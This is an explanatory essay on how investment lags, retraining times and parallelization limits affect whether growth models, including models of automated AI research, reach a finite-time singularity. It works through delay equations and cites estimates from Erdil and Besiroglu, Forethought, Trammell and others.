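x′(t) = k · x(t)^p, with p greater than 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu show how such a power can arise. If reinvestment can increase every input, including technology, and doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2^d, then output increases at a rate proportional to output raised to the power 2 − 1/d. When d is 1, the power is 1 and growth is exponential. If doubling all the inputs quadruples output, d is 2 and the power is 1.5.

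For any p above 1, x becomes infinite at the time

t = 1/((p − 1) · k · x(0)^(p − 1)).

With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting size of 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes six months, the second three months, and the third six weeks. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one year.

### Solving the equation one lag at a time

Now suppose that everything the economy adds takes effect only after a lag τ:

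x′(t) = k · x(t − τ)^p.

We can solve this one lag period at a time, like the fixed-lag equation for ordinary reinvestment. If p = 2, k = 1, the lag is one year, and the owners of one unit first reinvest at time 0, then x stays at 1 in the first year and rises to 2 in the second. This matches the earlier example with a = 1, because 1² is 1. In the third year, the rate of arrival rises from 1² to 2², and x reaches 4.3.

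| End of year | x with a one-year lag | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17 months |
| 3 | 4.3 | 9 months |
| 4 | 13 | 6 months |
| 5 | 78 | 16 weeks |
| 6 | 1,560 | 65 days |
| 7 | 340,000 | 35 days |

The lag keeps x finite at every date, whereas without it x would have become infinite at the end of the first year. The rate of arrival in any year depends only on values from the year before, and if those are finite, x can rise by only a finite amount. The same argument then applies to each later year. It holds for every p and for every fixed lag, however short.

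Growth still accelerates without limit. Once x is large, each lag raises it to roughly the p-th power. The exponent is about 1.7 in the last row of the table and slowly approaches 2. The growth rate is multiplied by about p over each lag, so with p = 2 the doubling time halves once a year, whereas without a lag it halves with every doubling.

In practice the difference can be small. In this example, x passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, during the twelfth year. Any real economy would hit a physical limit well before then, whether or not the equation has a singularity.

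### When part of the feedback is immediate

The argument fails if some of the feedback has no lag. Suppose that 1% of it acts at once and the other 99% after a year:

x′(t) = 0.01 · x(t)² + 0.99 · x(t − 1)².

Starting from a size of 1, the immediate part alone would take a century to produce a singularity. But the delayed part first makes x large, and the larger x is, the less time the immediate part takes. By the middle of the sixth year x is above 280, and from there the immediate part alone would take x to infinity in about four months, so the singularity occurs in the sixth year.

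For the same reason, a lag removes a singularity only if it has a minimum length, before which no investment takes effect. If investment takes effect as a moving average of past spending, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, a little of it works immediately, and the average delay only postpones the singularity.

A lag can even create a singularity if it applies to something that holds growth back. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, studied a family of population models in which people change the resources available to later generations. In the version where births exceed deaths and people gain from cooperating, the population x follows

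x′(t) = x(t) + x(t)²/(a + b · x(t − τ)).

The denominator is the carrying capacity, the resources that support the population. Nature provides a, and the population created the rest one lag earlier. The benefit of cooperation depends on the size of the population relative to these resources. People cooperate without delay.

Take a = b = 1 and an initial population of 1. Without a lag, resources keep pace with the population, the benefit per person never exceeds a fixed amount, and growth is exponential in the long run. With a long lag, resources stay at 2 while the population grows, and the population becomes infinite after ln(3), or about 1.1, units of time. (One unit is the time in which the population would multiply by 2.718 without cooperation.) Any lag longer than 1.1 gives the same date, because the singularity arrives before resources can respond. As Yukalov and colleagues shorten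 the lag below 1.1, the singularity moves later. Below a critical lag, which they find numerically, the singularity disappears and growth becomes exponential.

### Lags on capital and lags on research

An economy that does research has more than one feedback loop, and a lag may affect only some of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's model has two. Output is

Y = A · K^β,

where A is the level of technology and K is everything that reinvestment can accumulate, including AI workers. Technology improves according to

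A′/A = c · A^(−φ) · I^λ,

where I is spending on research and c is a constant. The factor A^(−φ) reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much faster technology improves when spending rises. The ratio λ/φ is the returns to research effort. Economists write it as r, but it has nothing to do with the interest rate. If research spending grows by 1% a year for a long time, technology ends up growing by r% a year.

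Suppose that spending on research and capital both grow by 1% a year. Output then grows by r% because of better technology and by β% because of more capital. If r + β is greater than 1, output grows faster than the investment that produced it, so investment can speed up too, and growth keeps accelerating until the singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. They take an estimate of r = 0.32 for the US economy from Bloom and colleagues' study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. With that value, β only has to exceed 0.68, and β is 1 if doubling all machines and workers doubles output.

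Suppose first that only capital has a lag. K then stays finite throughout each lag period, however fast output rises, so a singularity within that period would have to come from research alone, with better technology raising output and output funding more research. With K bounded, the equation for technology becomes A′ ∝ A^(1 + λ − φ), which has a singularity only if λ exceeds φ, that is, if r exceeds 1. Since r is 0.32, a construction lag removes the singularity from this model. When β is 1, each lag then raises the capital stock to roughly the power 1/(1 − r), or about 1.5.

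If only research has a lag, technology stays finite within each lag period, so a singularity would require the capital loop to explode by itself, which can happen only if β exceeds 1. With β = 1, capital grows exponentially at any given level of technology, so a lag on research also removes the singularity. Neither loop can produce a singularity by itself at these values, so delaying either one prevents it.

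In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a general method for measuring the strength of such loops, which is to multiply the elasticities along each one. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one. Lags therefore prevent a singularity only if the strengths of the loops without a lag add up to one or less.

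### Research on AI software

The returns to research may be above 1 in AI software, which includes the algorithms, training methods and data that determine how much an AI system can do with a given number of chips. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, better software would amount to more and better researchers on the same chips. No chip plant would have to open first, so construction lags could not prevent a singularity.

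Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of both training and running AI systems doubles about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind those gains is growing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

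These estimates rest on limited data, and "nothing else" includes the chips researchers need for experiments as well as for running AI systems. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to.

The loop does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they find signs that this effect has been growing. Passing the 15% threshold would not guarantee a singularity,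 because the elasticities can fall again as chips, data or human work become scarce. Growth would then speed up only for a while.

### Lags that keep shrinking

A fixed lag removes a singularity because only a limited number of rounds can take place before any given date. If better technology also shortens the lag, this may no longer be true. Suppose that the first round of reinvestment takes two years and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take

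2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

in total, and infinitely many of them finish by the end of the fourth year. If each round merely doubles output, output is infinite at that point. Shrinking lags can thus produce a singularity in an economy that would otherwise grow exponentially.

Output can become infinite by a finite date only if the lag shrinks quickly enough. If the first round takes two years, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total time grows without limit. The first ten rounds take 5.9 years, the first hundred 10.4 and the first thousand 15. Growth accelerates enormously, but output is finite at every date.

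Any minimum lag also removes the singularity, for the same reason that a fixed lag does. If the lag in the first example halves until it reaches a minimum of one week, the first seven rounds take almost four years, and after that there is one round a week. If the economy doubles in each round, it would then double every week indefinitely. A lower minimum would allow faster growth but would not bring back the singularity. Physical steps such as hardening concrete suggest that factories do have a minimum lag.

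### Retraining AI systems from scratch

Software research also has a lag, because developers cannot use most improvements in training methods until they have trained a new AI system, which takes about three months for the most capable ones. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, examines how much this lag would slow a software intelligence explosion.

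The note describes acceleration using N, the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Its central guess for N is five, with a plausible range from two to more than ten. In the underlying simple model, N equals r/(r − 1), so an N of five corresponds to r = 1.25.

If training takes time, doubling the overall pace requires halving the training time too. Developers could do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable system with half the computation, instead of a more capable one with the same computation. That doubling does not make the AI researchers better, so N rises from five to six. The time to the singularity from the same starting pace is proportional to N, so it becomes 20% longer.

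The effect is larger when acceleration is fast. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, N rises from one to two, and the singularity takes twice as long to arrive.

In this analysis, the singularity still occurs because the lag shrinks as fast as progress speeds up. Forethought points out that the argument depends on developers spreading training over more chips at once as training runs get shorter. If they cannot, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

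The note also contains a spreadsheet model that starts more abruptly, just after an AI system able to do all AI research has finished a 100-day training run. Its developers then use half the computing power from that run to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the system. The note compares this with a version in which every improvement takes effect immediately and all the computing power goes into research.

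| Doublings of software needed to double the pace (N) | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day first run | With retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In this analysis, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, or about twice as long if the first run took only 30 days. The delay was smaller in the first analysis because its training runs had already become much shorter by the time progress was this fast. Retraining would therefore matter most if full automation came suddenly.

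The singularity also survives in the spreadsheet, because each day's training improves the AI system at once. The original 100 days of training matter because they are a large total that new training has to outgrow. In the note's example, total effective training is only 1.6 times its initial value after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100 days. It reaches 13 times after 200 days. (The text says 100 times, which does not match the figures beside it.)

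A fixed lag would behave differently. Suppose that every improvement has to wait exactly 100 days before it makes the AI researchers more productive, and that training takes no computing power away from research. In the note's model, the quality of software is proportional to the r-th power of all the research done so far. If x is that cumulative research, and the researchers are as productive as the software of 100 days ago allows, then

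x′(t) = k · x(t − τ)^r,

which is the lagged equation from the start of this section with p = r. For N = 3, r is 1.5. At first, software would take about 36 days to double. It would be roughly 4 times as good as at the start after 100 days, 18 times after 200, 100 times after 300, 900 times after 400 and 18,000 times after 500. By then the spreadsheet version with retraining has already reached infinity. So even a lag that never shrinks would allow an enormous improvement in a year and a half, if returns to research stayed that high.

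Actual development probably falls between these versions. Some improvements do not need a new training run, such as better prompts, better tool use, additional training of an existing system, and ways to run it with less computation. These provide immediate feedback, and as the 1% example showed, a small amount can be enough to restore a singularity. But this feedback would have to keep producing gains on its own, and Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far such methods can go. They know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

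### How much research can be done in parallel

Standard growth models, including the one behind Forethought's estimates, allow research to go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would probably need several rounds of testing.

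Two factories produce twice as much as one, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible parallelization technology. Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, then limits useful research effort.

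In AI research the limit has two sources. Training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let more experiments run at once but do not shorten any of them. AI researchers also have to coordinate so that a million of them do not all try the same idea.

Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how quickly this limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the standard result is unchanged. If it rises more slowly, but still fast enough for progress to keep speeding up, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but does not lead to an explosion.

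Adding a limit on parallel work to Erdil and Besiroglu's research equation shows roughly when progress can still accelerate. Suppose that, on a fixed number of chips, the number of effective AI researchers is proportional to the quality of algorithms, A, and the number who can usefully work at once is proportional to A^m. The limit has no effect if m is 1 or more. If m is less than 1, progress accelerates only if m is greater than 1/r. At r = 1.5, each doubling of algorithm quality must therefore let at least 59% more researchers work usefully in parallel. With the same r and m = 0.8, the singularity takes two and a half times as long to arrive as in the standard model, from the same starting pace.

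Trammell's limit restricts how much progress is possible in a given period with the tools of the time. Better tools raise the limit, so it resembles a lag that shrinks as technology improves, and a singularity remains possible in two of the three cases. A fixed lag of 100 days, by contrast, does not restrict how much researchers can achieve in one round, but it rules out a singularity because it stays at 100 days however good the technology becomes.

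If AI algorithms had improved more slowly than research effort grew, there would be no explosion in Trammell's model either. But evidence that they improved faster, such as the estimates of r above 1, is no longer enough to predict one. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to employ them. If he is right, the historical record contains little information about the second limit.

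Automation might raise the limit considerably at the start. Copies of an AI system can begin with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but a fast-growing population of AI researchers could still reach the new limit. AI systems could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, for instance by judging better which experiments to run.

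Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The experiment would have to separate the effort agents waste duplicating one another's work from the slowdown as easy improvements run out. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how far investing in them can raise the limit.
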